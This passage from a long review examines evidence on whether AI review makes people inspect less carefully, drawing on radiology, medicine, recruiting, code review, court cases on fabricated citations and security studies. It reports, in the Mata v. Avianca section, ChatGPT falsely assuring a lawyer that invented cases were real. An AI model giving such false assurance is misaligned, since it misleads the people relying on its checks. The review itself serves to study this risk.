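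Al-Bazzaz and colleagues distinguish two forms of automation bias. People may shift toward the AI's balance between misses and false alarms, or they may make more mistakes of every kind. Their results look like a shift in balance, because the AI alone had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 96%. Such a shift can be useful if the AI's balance suits the task. But when the supplier runs the AI reviewer, the buyer does not choose that balance. If the supplier has set the reviewer to avoid weak comments, the engineer may start to ignore weak suspicions too.

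The sessions with AI all came second, so practice might explain part of the faster reading and the fall in false alarms.

### Second readers who doubted the AI

Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, found that radiologists corrected an AI's errors more readily than a colleague's. Four radiologists acted as second readers, reviewing the mammograms of 220 women, with 95 cancers among them, after a first reader had marked suspicious areas. The first reader, assigned at random, was either a commercial AI or one of five other radiologists. A separate random draw decided whether the second reader was told which it was. The AI's marks looked the same as the radiologists'.

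Second readers were more likely to overturn a wrong first reading if it came from the AI. The odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high after an AI reading as after a human reading that was equally correct or incorrect. Knowing who the first reader was also raised the share of cases in which the second reader corrected an error, from 13.6% to 19.1%.

Because the assignment was random, this is good evidence that people can be more critical of an AI than of a colleague. However, the effect came mainly from false alarms. Across human and AI first readers, the second readers removed 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) but found only 20 of the 52 cancers that the first reader had missed (38%). A radiologist can reject a false alarm by judging a marked spot harmless, but has to search the areas nobody marked to find a missed cancer. That search is closer to what the retailer's engineer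 must do after an approval.

The radiologists' doubts also led them, in 13 readings, to dismiss a real cancer that the AI had marked, though they never dismissed one that a human first reader had marked. The final readings caught 85.2% of cancers when the AI went first and 90.7% when a human did, and the 13 dismissals are enough to account for that gap. Overall accuracy was also lower with the AI first (80.8% compared with 85.0%), largely because this AI raised more false alarms than the human readers did.

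The second readers had help that buyers rarely get. Before they started, they practiced on ten cases and read a one-page summary of the AI's accuracy and typical mistakes. Their set also contained far more cancers than usual, which may have kept them alert.

This and the British eye-tracking study suggest that a person can distrust an AI's warnings and still be reassured when it gives none. An engineer who complains that the AI reviewer raises too many trivial points may quickly dismiss its comments, but won't necessarily search harder when it makes none.

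### Wrong advice to trained professionals

A 2026 trial by Qazi and colleagues found that physicians trained in AI were still vulnerable to its errors. According to Sánchez, the 44 physicians had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. They worked through six written cases and could consult a language model. For one group, the model's advice on three of the cases contained serious planted errors. That group reasoned less accurately than the group with unmodified advice. Because every participant had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether the training reduced the harm from those errors.

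The problem also arises with human advice. Gaube and colleagues gave physicians the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and it reduced their diagnostic accuracy by a similar amount in both cases. A buyer who replaces an AI's approval with a senior engineer's signature might therefore see the same drop in scrutiny.

Even a poor AI can help on the cases it gets right. Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed bone X-rays to 54 students and 40 qualified radiographers, the staff who take such images. The AI's diagnosis was correct for only 12 of the 21 examinations. Its feedback improved accuracy except when the AI was wrong or when students examined X-rays that showed an injury or disease. Participants' trust in the AI fell during the study, but this didn't remove the harm from its errors.

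### Whether better AI makes people try less

If people check less because they trust a machine, a more accurate machine might make them check less still. Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* offers a simple model of this. A recruiter has to decide whether a job candidate is good, and an AI's signal gives the probability *x* that the candidate is. The recruiter can go with the likelier answer without further effort, or spend effort *C* to find out the truth. The likelier answer is wrong with probability *x* or 1 − *x*, whichever is smaller, so checking is worthwhile only if *x* lies between *C* and 1 − *C*.

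Suppose checking is worth a recruiter's effort only when the risk of error is above 10%. If the AI leaves a 12% risk, the recruiter checks and gets the answer right. If a better AI leaves an 8% risk, the recruiter doesn't check and is wrong 8% of the time, so the better AI leads to worse decisions. This result depends on the model's assumption that a check always reveals the truth.

The recruiter in the model knows about the 8% risk and accepts it because a check would cost more, so the recruiter is neither harmfully complacent nor falsely assured. A retailer who knew the remaining defect rate could sensibly make the same choice, but one who thought the rate was 3% when it was 8% would be relying on false information.

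To test the model, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to each judge the mathematical ability of 44 job applicants. An international test had measured the real ability of the people behind the applications. Dell'Acqua randomly gave each recruiter recommendations from one of three AIs, or no AI, and told those with an AI how accurate it was. The first 12 applications were for practice. The results below cover the other 32, for the 162 recruiters who passed an attention check. They combine the average for recruiters without AI with Dell'Acqua's estimates of each AI's effect.

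| AI's accuracy | Recommendations followed | Correct decisions | Accuracy score (1 to 10) | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | none given | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20.2 |
| About 75% | 53% | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30.2 |
| About 85% | 74% | 74.4% | 7.16 | 18.8 |
| Over 99% | 85% | 84.8% | 7.84 | 18.8 |

The 75% accurate AI made recruiters spend about 10 seconds longer on each application than recruiters without AI spent. Recruiters with the 85% accurate AI spent about a second and a half less than those without AI, but that difference could easily be chance, so there is little sign that the more accurate AI reduced their work. The groups did not clearly differ in how often they clicked to open parts of an application.

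The evidence on accuracy is weaker still. On the decision whether to interview a candidate, the two groups' accuracy differed by one percentage point, which is well within chance (p = 0.5). The difference is clearer on the 10-point score, which also reflects how confident the recruiters were (p = 0.05 to 0.06). In Dell'Acqua's figures, recruiters with the 85% AI did slightly better than those without AI, though not by a statistically clear margin. The figures therefore do not support the claim, from a popular book quoted in *Human-AI collaboration* (Collins, 2024), that recruiters with high-quality AI did worse than those with none.

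These recruiters also lost accuracy by overruling good advice, which is a problem for the idea that they relied on the AI too much. A recruiter who accepted every recommendation from the 85% AI would have been right about 85% of the time, but the recruiters who had it were right about 74% of the time. Physicians in a trial by Goh and colleagues, which Sánchez reviews, also made little use of a strong model. They scored 76% on difficult diagnostic cases with GPT-4 and 74% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

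Dell'Acqua's experiment is therefore only limited evidence that better AI leads to worse inspection. It does suggest that people look longer when they know an AI is often wrong. The retailer's engineer has no accuracy figure for the AI reviewer, and so doesn't have that reason to look longer.

### Screening trials in which AI improved results

In large trials with real patients, AI has improved screening overall. The largest that Sánchez reviews is MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to the usual reading by two radiologists. AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 for the usual reading, and radiologists had 44% fewer images to read.

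To test whether the AI had made radiologists overlook cancers, the trial also counted cancers diagnosed between screening rounds, when some missed cancers come to light. There were 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, which met the trial's standard for being no worse. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without it, and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. If radiologists became less careful with images the AI rated as safe, the harm was smaller than the benefit of using AI.

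AI has also helped doctors who examine the bowel with a camera. In one trial, doctors found adenomas, growths that can become cancerous, in 40.4% of patients without AI and in 54.8% with software that marks possible growths during the examination. In another trial, the software raised the share from 20.3% to 29.1%.

These results are consistent with the experiments in which AI errors misled people. Suppose an AI marks 90 of 100 cancers and misses 10. If readers behave as they did in the British eye-tracking study, they will find about four of the 10 it missed instead of seven. The AI still improves the total if its marks help them find at least four more of the other 90.

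By the time the engineer inspects an approved module, the contractor has presumably fixed the serious defects that the AI reviewer reported, which benefits the retailer. Any serious defect that remains is one that the AI missed or did not rate as serious enough to stop delivery. An engineer looking for it is in the same position as a radiologist reading a scan with a cancer that the AI has not marked, the situation in which the experiments found the largest loss of sensitivity.

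Working with AI may also affect how well people inspect without it. Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centers that had introduced AI for bowel examinations. In examinations without AI, the doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients in the three months before AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after. The study was not randomized, and Sánchez notes that seasonal differences or a change in the mix of patients could explain the drop.

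## What AI review does to human review of code and legal documents

The results from hospitals may not carry over to code, and few researchers have tested this directly. A radiologist looks for a few known kinds of abnormality, while the retailer's engineer has to read a program in which almost anything could be wrong. An AI review of code also usually includes written comments, which might help the engineer understand the module.

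### Starting from an AI's comments

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, ran the earliest direct test, with 29 developers who had programmed for 11 years on average. The researchers planted 48 issues in six small programs, such as a stopwatch and a to-do list, each written in both Java and Python. Some issues were bugs, but most were weaknesses such as duplicated code or documentation that did not match the program.

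The developers reviewed some programs by hand. For others, they started from a review by GPT-4, the model behind ChatGPT Plus at the time. For the rest, they started from a review that listed every planted issue. The researchers had written this last review themselves but presented it as automatic, to imitate a much better future tool. The researchers analyzed 24 reviews in each condition.

| | By hand | Starting from GPT-4's review | Starting from the complete review |
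|---|---|---|---|
| Issues in the final review (average) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted issues found (median) | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviews together | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Minutes per review (average) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence in the review (1 to 5, average) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

The developers kept an average of 89% of the issues GPT-4 had written. (Dividing the average counts, 7.1 issues kept out of 8.8, gives 81%, perhaps because developers dropped a larger share of the issues in longer reviews.) They also looked mostly at the code it had flagged. Developers working by hand commented on a wider range of lines, and two of them reviewing the same program were more likely to comment on different parts of it.

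GPT-4's help made the developers' reviews longer, but they contained no more of the planted issues than reviews done by hand, about 50% in both cases. GPT-4 had already named 42% of the issues on average, so the developers added few that it had missed. If they had found half of the remaining issues, the rate for people working by hand, their total would have been about 71%. This comparison is rough and probably exaggerates the loss, because the issues GPT-4 missed may also have been harder for people to find.

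Two outside developers rated each issue's severity from 1 to 3. The planted issues averaged 2.2 and the other issues GPT-4 raised averaged 1.6, so the extra length came mostly from minor points. For example, GPT-4 suggested adding comments to code that was already clear, but missed a bug that converted numbers to base 8 instead of base 16.

The developers still did some searching of their own. On average, they added nearly five issues to GPT-4's list and between five and six to the complete list. The AI-assisted reviews took longer on average, though the difference could be chance. Tufano and colleagues attribute the lack of time savings to the work of reading and checking the AI's comments.

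The small differences in confidence could also be due to chance, so the developers did not clearly become surer of their reviews. This is some evidence against false assurance. But a buyer who hears that both an AI and a person reviewed the code would expect them to catch more issues than a person alone, and in this experiment they caught no more of the planted ones.

GPT-4 is long out of date, and a current model would probably find far more issues in programs this short. The results from the condition with the complete review suggest that people would then keep the AI's correct findings but still spend time checking them. A more important limit is that the experiment tested comments, not approvals. The closest it came to a false approval was when GPT-4 reported no issues in the Python stopwatch program, which had four planted ones. Too few developers reviewed that program to draw a conclusion.

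Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with current models. In October 2026, Yang and colleagues still cited it as the controlled evidence on how AI reviews affect human reviewers. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) lists AI review of AI-written code as one kind of evidence whose value to human reviewers still needs testing.

A more recent survey fits the finding about attention. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 2,590 developers at a large software company in July and August 2026. Of those asked how they respond to AI comments on code they review, 89% said they check whether the comments are valid, and 57% said they use them to understand the change or guide their attention. Neither practice helps a reviewer find a defect that the AI didn't mention.

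### Code that AI wrote and code that AI approved

Most experiments on trust in AI code test how people treat code they believe an AI wrote, not code an AI has approved. AI both wrote and approved the payments module. Several studies have found that people are warier of AI-written code, but that wariness may not protect the retailer.

In *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026), Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labeled some passages as the output of a fictional AI tool. Each passage carried the label for only some participants.

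Participants looked at the labeled passages for longer, although the label made little difference for very short ones. One 25-line passage got about 15 extra seconds, an increase of 60%. The length of participants' eye movements, which indicates whether someone is reading closely or skimming, did not change, but many participants said they had read the labeled code more thoroughly. The study did not measure how many of the planted faults they found, so it is unclear whether the extra time helped.

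*Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) describes an experiment by Tang and colleagues in which 28 participants checked and repaired AI-generated code. Those who knew where the code came from put more effort into some kinds of checking and performed better in some respects.

*The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) reports a much larger experiment that found no such benefit. Its 385 participants reviewed a code change and decided whether to accept a proposed revision to it, which was labeled as the work of a person or an AI. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, but participants accepted incorrect revisions more often when the code was complex. That is a bad sign for buyers, because a second check would be most useful on complex code.

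*Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches* (Iannone, Camporese and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people who had chosen a security patch would change their minds on learning that an AI had written it. The study had 125 participants, and the analysis covers 93 of them: 79 master's students and all 14 professionals. For each of four real security flaws, participants chose the better of two patches. AI models had written both patches, but the researchers then told participants that a person had written one and an AI the other.

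Participants switched to the other patch in 17% of cases when told that the one they had chosen came from an AI, and in 6% when told that it came from a person. The students accounted for the whole difference. The professionals switched in 2 of 28 cases either way, but that is too few cases to rule out a bias.

Familiarity with AI may partly explain why studies disagree. In Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues' *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases* (2026), 447 Microsoft engineers reviewed four pieces of code. Nearly all of them used AI to write code themselves, and a note that the code's author had used AI did not detectably change their ratings or the number of comments they wrote. In an earlier study at a Chinese technology company, reviewers rated AI users as less competent, but this effect came almost entirely from reviewers who had not adopted AI.

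The Microsoft engineers rated the same code higher when it was labelled as a principal engineer's work than as a beginner's. A respected supplier's name might influence a buyer in the same way.

An AI approval can falsely assure even a buyer who strongly distrusts AI-written code. Suppose the retailer's engineer correctly believes that 30% of AI-written modules have a serious defect. The engineer also believes that the AI reviewer catches 95% of these defects and rejects 10% of sound modules. By the formula for the remaining defect rate, about 2% of approved modules should then be defective. If the reviewer actually catches only half of the defects, the rate is about 19%. By overestimating the reviewer, the engineer has a false assurance of about 17 percentage points.

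Distrust of AI-written code may make an AI reviewer's approval more reassuring, because someone who worries about the code wants it checked, and the reviewer's report shows that it was. The approval gives an engineer a reason to stop looking, unlike a label saying that AI wrote the code, which gives a reason to look harder.

The patch experiment gives slight evidence of this. All the participants knew that both patches had passed the relevant tests. The professionals mentioned security in 27% of their reasons for choosing a patch, compared with 49% for the students. Iannone and colleagues suggest that the professionals may have taken correctness for granted because of the tests and concentrated on other qualities, such as good coding practice. If so, they relied on an earlier check while giving little weight to who had written the code. This is a guess, because the experiment included only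 14 professionals and no group judged untested patches.

People who are careful with one kind of check are not necessarily careful with another. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed developers who work with coding agents, which ask for permission before taking certain actions. Developers' general code review habits were not associated with how often they approved these actions without looking closely. An engineer who reads AI-written code carefully may likewise only glance at an AI reviewer's report.

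### Companies and projects that installed an AI reviewer

Experiments last an hour or two, and people may behave differently once AI review is part of their daily work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed record of such a change. It follows a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

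Over the period, the share of pull requests with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The share that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. Comments also became rarer among the pull requests that a person reviewed.

A heavier workload could also explain these figures, which look like people leaving the checking to the AI. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half. The typical reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month throughout, and roughly doubled the number approved without comment. Reviewers therefore seem to have done about as much detailed review as before, spread over far more code. For every 100 pull requests at the start, there were about 310 by the end, and the number with no human review rose from about 11 to about 99.

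The AI reviews may have made human reviewers more comfortable with silent approvals, or the reviewers may have run out of time. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations. Late in the period, the company also began to approve some changes automatically, so part of the fall in human review resulted from policy rather than individual carelessness.

At the same company, reviewers apparently gave AI-written code somewhat more attention when they commented at all, even as human review declined overall and AI review took its place. After the mandate, pull requests that the company had labeled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments than comparable ones and took about 20% longer to go from the first human review to the merge.

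The company's rough measures of quality did not get worse. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality, but many serious defects would not affect that share. For example, a developer who discovered the double charge could fix it with an ordinary change that does not count as a reversal.

In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 78% of developers said AI had improved the quality of their reviews, and 4% said it had made it worse. On speed, 68% reported an improvement and 11% a decline. Yet 35% said that at least half the time, they reviewed less thoroughly than they wanted. Compared with before AI-assisted coding, 47% said this happened more often and 19% said less often.

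Developers who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty keeping up with the volume of changes than those who didn't, probably because people with heavier workloads turned to AI. One interviewee said of colleagues in a hurry, "they want an approval, they don't want a review".

About 71% of survey respondents also said their reviews had shifted toward things like the design and purpose of a change. Some interviewees who trusted AI to catch defects said they worried less about the details. This division of labor may work well when the AI catches those defects, but a person who looks only at the design may miss the double charge if the AI does.

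Maintainers of open-source projects decide which changes enter a project. In *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026) compared 689 maintainers who had begun to use GitHub's Copilot reviewer with 1,902 who had not. Adopters then handled about 14% more review comments per pull request and 10% more pull requests.

The extra comments may include Copilot's own, so they do not necessarily mean that people looked harder. Agarwal and colleagues warn that bot comments can make human reviewers appear to put in more effort than they did unless researchers count them separately. Xu and colleagues also found that people's pull requests merged slightly faster with a Copilot review than without one, while those from automated accounts merged more slowly. The researchers did not measure defects, so the faster merges could reflect better code or less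 careful checking.

*Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) reports that after a company introduced a review bot, the average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes. Developers acted on 73.8% of the bot's comments. At least at that company, they did not use the bot mainly as a reason to approve code faster, though a before-and-after comparison cannot rule out other causes for the increase.

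How much people act on AI comments depends on the tool. *Does AI Code Review Lead to Code Changes?* (Sun, Kuang and colleagues, 2025) examined more than 22,000 comments from 16 AI review tools in 178 projects and found that their effectiveness varied widely. Comments were more likely to lead to changes if they were short, included code or came from a review that someone had requested manually. A person who requests a review probably intends to read it, but this is less certain when every delivery comes with one automatically.

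None of these field studies counted the serious defects that human reviewers missed after an AI had approved the code. A company could count them by tracing defects found in use back to the original review, as Yang and colleagues did to build their benchmark. It could then compare changes that had an AI approval with similar changes that did not.

### Lawyers who asked AI to check their citations

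No experiment like that of Tufano and colleagues seems to exist for legal work. The most informative evidence comes from court opinions about lawyers who filed false citations, because the lawyers had to explain how they checked their work.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal court in New York dealt with a brief that cited nonexistent cases. Steven Schwartz, a lawyer for a passenger suing the airline, had used ChatGPT for the research. He asked ChatGPT whether one of the cases was real and whether the others were fake. He got the answer that the cases were real and that he could find them in standard legal databases, where a search would have exposed the error.

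Schwartz's colleague Peter LoDuca signed the brief after looking it over for style, but he did not read the cases because he trusted Schwartz's research. The brief appeared to have been checked twice, by the chatbot and by a lawyer, but neither check involved reading the cases. The court fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, partly because they stood by the cases after the airline's lawyers and the court had questioned them. The judge did not object to lawyers using AI to help them, but held that they remain responsible for the accuracy of what they file.

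The lawyer in *Noland v. Land of the Free* (California Court of Appeal, 2025) told the court that he had drafted the briefs himself, improved the writing with ChatGPT and then checked the result for errors with other AI platforms. He filed the briefs without reading the final text. In the opening brief, 21 of the 23 case quotations were fabricated.

The court fined him $10,000 and said that lawyers must personally read and verify every citation they file. He had said he did not know that generative AI often invents legal sources. His case more clearly shows an AI check replacing human inspection, because he used the other platforms specifically to find errors and did not then read the text himself.

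The opposing lawyers had good reason to look for mistakes in the brief, but they did not notice the problem, or at least did not report it to the court, so the court declined to award them their fees. This should worry a buyer who assumes that a suspicious reader will catch whatever an AI reviewer misses.

Two cases cannot show how often this happens, and courts see only the false citations that somebody catches. The cases also do not prove that an AI's assurance caused anyone to skip a check, since a lawyer in a hurry might have filed the same brief unread. False citations are unusually easy to verify, whereas a lawyer who reviews an AI-approved contract may have to notice that a limit on liability is missing, and cannot look up in a database whether it should be there.

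### Buyers of outsourced work

No published experiment appears to have tested buyers of outsourced work. The developers in these studies reviewed code for an experimenter, an employer or a project they belonged to. None had bought the code from an outside supplier, and none gave up a legal right by approving it. The clients in *Mata* and *Noland* were buyers, but the court opinions are about what their lawyers did, not whether the clients examined the briefs.

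A buyer could be more careful than these participants. The retailer knows that the contractor wants to be paid and may have chosen the AI reviewer's settings, so it has a reason to be suspicious that a colleague would not have. It also loses money directly if customers leave after being charged twice.

Other differences could make a buyer less careful. A colleague can often ask the author why the code works as it does, but the contractor's developer may have moved to another project before the retailer's engineer thinks of a question. Even inside a company, asking the author is becoming less reliable. In the survey by Newman and colleagues, 49% of respondents said that authors were more often unable to explain a change than before AI-assisted coding, and 26% said this happened less often. The retailer may also believe that the contract will make the contractor pay for any defect, and so see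 less need to inspect.

An experiment could measure the balance of these effects. Researchers would give professional buyers the same delivery with planted defects and show a random half of the buyers an AI approval. They would tie part of each buyer's pay to the defects the buyer missed before acceptance, and ask how likely it is that a serious defect remains. Tufano and colleagues asked developers only how confident they were in their own reviews, without asking them to estimate the defects left in the code.

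## Why people with AI help overrate the work

Buyers learn much of what they know about a delivery from the people who made it. If a contractor's developer sincerely believes that a payments module is sound, the buyer will probably be told that it is, and AI help may have shaped that belief. Researchers have studied such beliefs mainly by asking programmers to write security-sensitive code, with or without an AI assistant, and then to rate their own work. The researchers also graded the code, so they could compare the programmers' ratings with its actual quality. The AI in these experiments helped write the code but did not formally approve it.

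### The Stanford experiment

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?*, Perry, Srivastava and colleagues (2023) gave 47 people up to two hours for a set of short programming tasks. They randomly assigned 33 people to use an assistant based on a 2022 version of Codex, OpenAI's model for writing code, and the other 14 to work without one. Everyone could search the internet and knew that the tasks concerned security. The researchers graded the answers to five tasks and excluded a sixth because its wording was too vague.

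| Task | Secure answers with AI (of 33) | Secure answers without AI (of 14) |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt a text (Python) | 7 (21%) | 6 (43%) |
| Sign a message with a digital key (Python) | 1 (3%) | 3 (21%) |
| Open files from one permitted folder only (Python) | 4 (12%) | 4 (29%) |
| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | 12 (36%) | 7 (50%) |
| Turn a number into text with commas (C) | 7 (21%) | 2 (14%) |

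The AI group gave a smaller share of secure answers on every task except the one in C, where the results were mixed. On the encryption task, its members more often used trivial methods, such as swapping each letter for another. On the folder task, the assistant's code often checked only that a file's address began with the name of the permitted folder, so it would open a file elsewhere if a shortcut inside that folder led to it.

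Participants also rated how secure they thought each answer was. The AI group's average rating was higher than the other group's on all five tasks. Among people whose encryption code was insecure, the average rating was 3.5 with AI and 2.0 without. Within the AI group, people with insecure answers trusted the assistant more than people with secure ones did, with average trust of 4.0 compared with 1.5 on the folder task.

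Some of these averages come from very few people. By the researchers' grading, only two people without AI gave an insecure answer to the encryption task, and only four people with AI solved the folder task securely. The higher average rating on all five tasks is better evidence, though Perry and colleagues report no statistical test for it.

The difference in security is also less certain than the table suggests. When the researchers pooled the five tasks and adjusted for participants' backgrounds, the odds of a secure answer were about half as high with AI as without it. The p-value was 0.056, just above the usual threshold of 0.05. When they also corrected for testing five tasks, no single task showed a clear difference.

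One of the simpler comparisons may contain a mistake. The paper's text says that 7% of the people without AI wrote database code that an attacker could exploit, but its table gives 21%. The reported p-value of 0.041 fits 7%. With 21%, the p-value would be about 0.3, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

About two-thirds of the participants were undergraduates and only 15% were professionals, and no customer would use what they wrote. The control group was so small that each person counted for 7 percentage points. The AI was also far weaker than current ones, and often answered in another language when participants wanted C. Similar tools were already improving. *Assessing the Security of GitHub Copilot's Generated Code*, a 2023 replication study, found that the share of insecure suggestions had fallen from 36.5% to 27.3% in newer versions of Copilot.

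### Experiments with other tools and developers

Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues (2022), in *Lost at C*, had found much less harm. They gave 58 people, nearly all students, two weeks to write a shopping-list program in C. Half had help from a weaker version of Codex. On average, the AI group had fewer security bugs per line of code than the group without AI. A statistical test supported the more modest claim that the AI group's rate of severe bugs was at most 10% higher.

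The AI group looks slightly worse when severe bugs are counted per working function (a small unit of a program), with 2.21 compared with 2.09 in the other group. People in the AI group had typed about 60% of the code themselves, and this code contained 63% of the bugs, so the AI's code was about as buggy as their own.

The Stanford experiment also found no clear harm in C, so these results conflict with it less than they first appear to. Sandoval and colleagues did not ask participants how secure they thought their code was, so their results cannot confirm or contradict the finding about confidence.

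Two experiments from 2026 studied working developers. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) hired 159 developers through Upwork, a freelancing website, to build part of a web application in which users register, log in and manage a list of links. One group used no AI, another used the free version of Google's Gemini and a third used the paid version. The researchers asked all of them to pay attention to security, then gave each program a point for each of five common weaknesses it avoided.

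| | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured security (0 to 5, average) | 1.81 | 2.07 | 2.26 |
| Self-rated security (1 to 7, average) | 5.23 | 5.41 | 5.48 |
| Programs that stored passwords insecurely | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| Programs open to forged requests | 96% | 93% | 96% |

The measured scores cover the 138 developers whose programs worked. The differences between the groups' scores were not statistically significant. Gemini users were less likely to store passwords insecurely, but nearly everyone left the program open to forged requests. In a forged request, another website makes a logged-in user's browser send a command the user didn't intend. In a payments module, the same weakness might let a hostile website trigger a refund.

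All three groups rated their code much more highly than its scores justified. Developers without AI earned 36% of the available points, but their average self-rating was 71% of the way up the scale. With paid Gemini, the figures were 45% and 75%. The two scales measure different things, so the gap between them doesn't measure the amount of false assurance. But the gap was no wider with AI than without, and confidence and security were both slightly higher with AI. The developers worked remotely, so the researchers had to rely on them to report which AI they had used.

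In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) had 44 freelance developers each do one task with GitHub's Copilot and another without it. The tasks were to open a secure connection to a server and to read the number of unread messages in a user's Gmail inbox, with the user's permission. The developers knew the researchers would check for security.

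None of the programs was fully secure, with or without Copilot. For example, no developer's connection code checked that the server's name matched the one on its certificate. Without this check, an attacker can pose as the server.

Most of the developers still agreed with the statement "I believe that I solved this task securely". On the Gmail task, 17 of the 22 who used Copilot agreed, compared with 14 of the 22 who worked without it. On the connection task, 14 agreed after using Copilot and 17 after working without it. Across both tasks, developers agreed in 31 of 44 answers both with and without Copilot. Three developers said that their code was not secure when they had used Copilot, compared with eight when they had not. Copilot might make people slower to admit a problem, but the researchers found no statistically significant effect on the self-ratings.

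The Stanford experiment's finding of overconfidence has held up well, as professional developers with newer tools also believed that insecure code was secure. It is much less clear that AI causes this, because developers without AI were about as overconfident. The two newer experiments did not support the claim that AI makes code less secure. An experiment by Asare and colleagues, which Jost and colleagues describe, even found that solutions to a complex problem were more secure with Copilot, though it found no effect on an easier problem.

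The newer experiments were too small to rule out a modest effect of AI on confidence, and they used models that are now outdated. Still, the retailer should not assume that a developer working without AI is a better judge of their own code. AI help may make the code better or worse, but there is little sign that it helps people tell which.

### Explanations

Some of the reasons people give for trusting AI's work have little to do with whether the work is right. In the study by Jost and colleagues, 12 developers said they trusted Gemini because its explanations were informative. One of them pointed out that it had also added comments to the code.

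*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports several experiments in which a total of 301 people read a language model's answers to exam or trivia questions and estimated the probability that each answer was right. In the main experiments, the researchers varied the length of the explanation and how sure it sounded. The shortest texts, about nine words long, gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am sure". The longest had typical lengths of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model.

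Participants rated answers as more likely to be correct when the explanations were longer, but they did not get better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one right and one wrong answer, they would rate the right one higher about 54% of the time after long explanations and 57% of the time after the shortest ones, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities, which participants did not see, would be higher for the right answer 75% to 78% of the time across the three models tested. These probabilities therefore contained information about the models' errors that their ordinary explanations mostly left out.

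A long explanation can persuade because it contains several statements that sound right. A reader who does not know the subject can check only whether the statements fit together, and a model can write a coherent explanation of a wrong answer. In the multiple-choice experiments, participants chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

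The experiment probably exaggerates how much people overestimate AI in ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately included many questions that the models were unsure about. Most participants also had no special knowledge of the subjects. The manager who signs for the payments module is closer to their position than the retailer's engineer, who can read and test the code. A two-page report from an AI reviewer may reassure that manager more than a single line would, even if the report contains no better evidence that the module works.

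### Code that runs

People also trust code because it works when they try it. Seventeen of the developers in the study by Jost and colleagues said they trusted Gemini's suggestions because these were mostly correct or worked as expected. This is reasonable evidence that the code does its ordinary job but weak evidence about security, because an insecure program usually behaves normally until someone attacks it.

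One participant in the Stanford experiment asked the assistant for code to sign a message. The code failed to run because it was missing a line that loads an outside library. The participant worked this out from the error message, fixed it, wrote some tests and submitted the code once it passed them. The code was still insecure, and none of the tests checked for the weakness. Finding and fixing a real problem may well have felt like a thorough check.

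The results from Mousavi and colleagues fit this explanation only loosely. If AI raises confidence partly by getting the program to run, it should do so mainly on tasks where people would otherwise fail. On the Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers got their program to work with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 without it, and more of the Copilot users thought their program was secure. On the connection task, everyone's program worked, and Copilot users were no more confident than the others. But the difference in confidence was only three people on each task, which could easily be due to chance.

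The contractor's developer would miss the double charge in the payments module in the same way. The developer can make a hundred test purchases and see a hundred correct charges, because the bank's test system replies at once. Each successful purchase makes the developer more confident in the module, but none of them tests what happens when the reply comes late.

### AI as a second opinion

A developer who has doubts can ask the AI to check the work. One developer who used Gemini described this as "another pair of eyes that might notice something you've missed". In *From Preventive to Reactive*, Bappy, Hossain and colleagues (2026) interviewed 15 professional software engineers and watched them code with an AI. None of those they watched mentioned security in their first instructions to the AI, even if they had just explained the relevant risk in the interview. Some engineers said they ask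 the AI at the end whether any security concerns remain. A lot depends on that answer if nobody considered security while writing the code.

To test how much an AI review would find, Mousavi and colleagues took 38 of the developers' saved chats with Copilot and added a request to review the code and improve its security. On the connection task, Copilot replaced an outdated or unspecified security standard in 13 of 14 cases, but added the missing check of the server's name in only 42%. On the Gmail task, it gave advice on storing keys and passwords, but did not mention three other protections that were missing from every program.

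A developer who followed this advice on the Gmail task could easily have concluded that the program was now secure. The advice was sensible, which might make it harder to suspect that something else was missing. Developers also may not act on an AI check's recommendations. During the experiment itself, one developer asked Copilot for a security review, received several recommendations and finished the task without making any of the changes.

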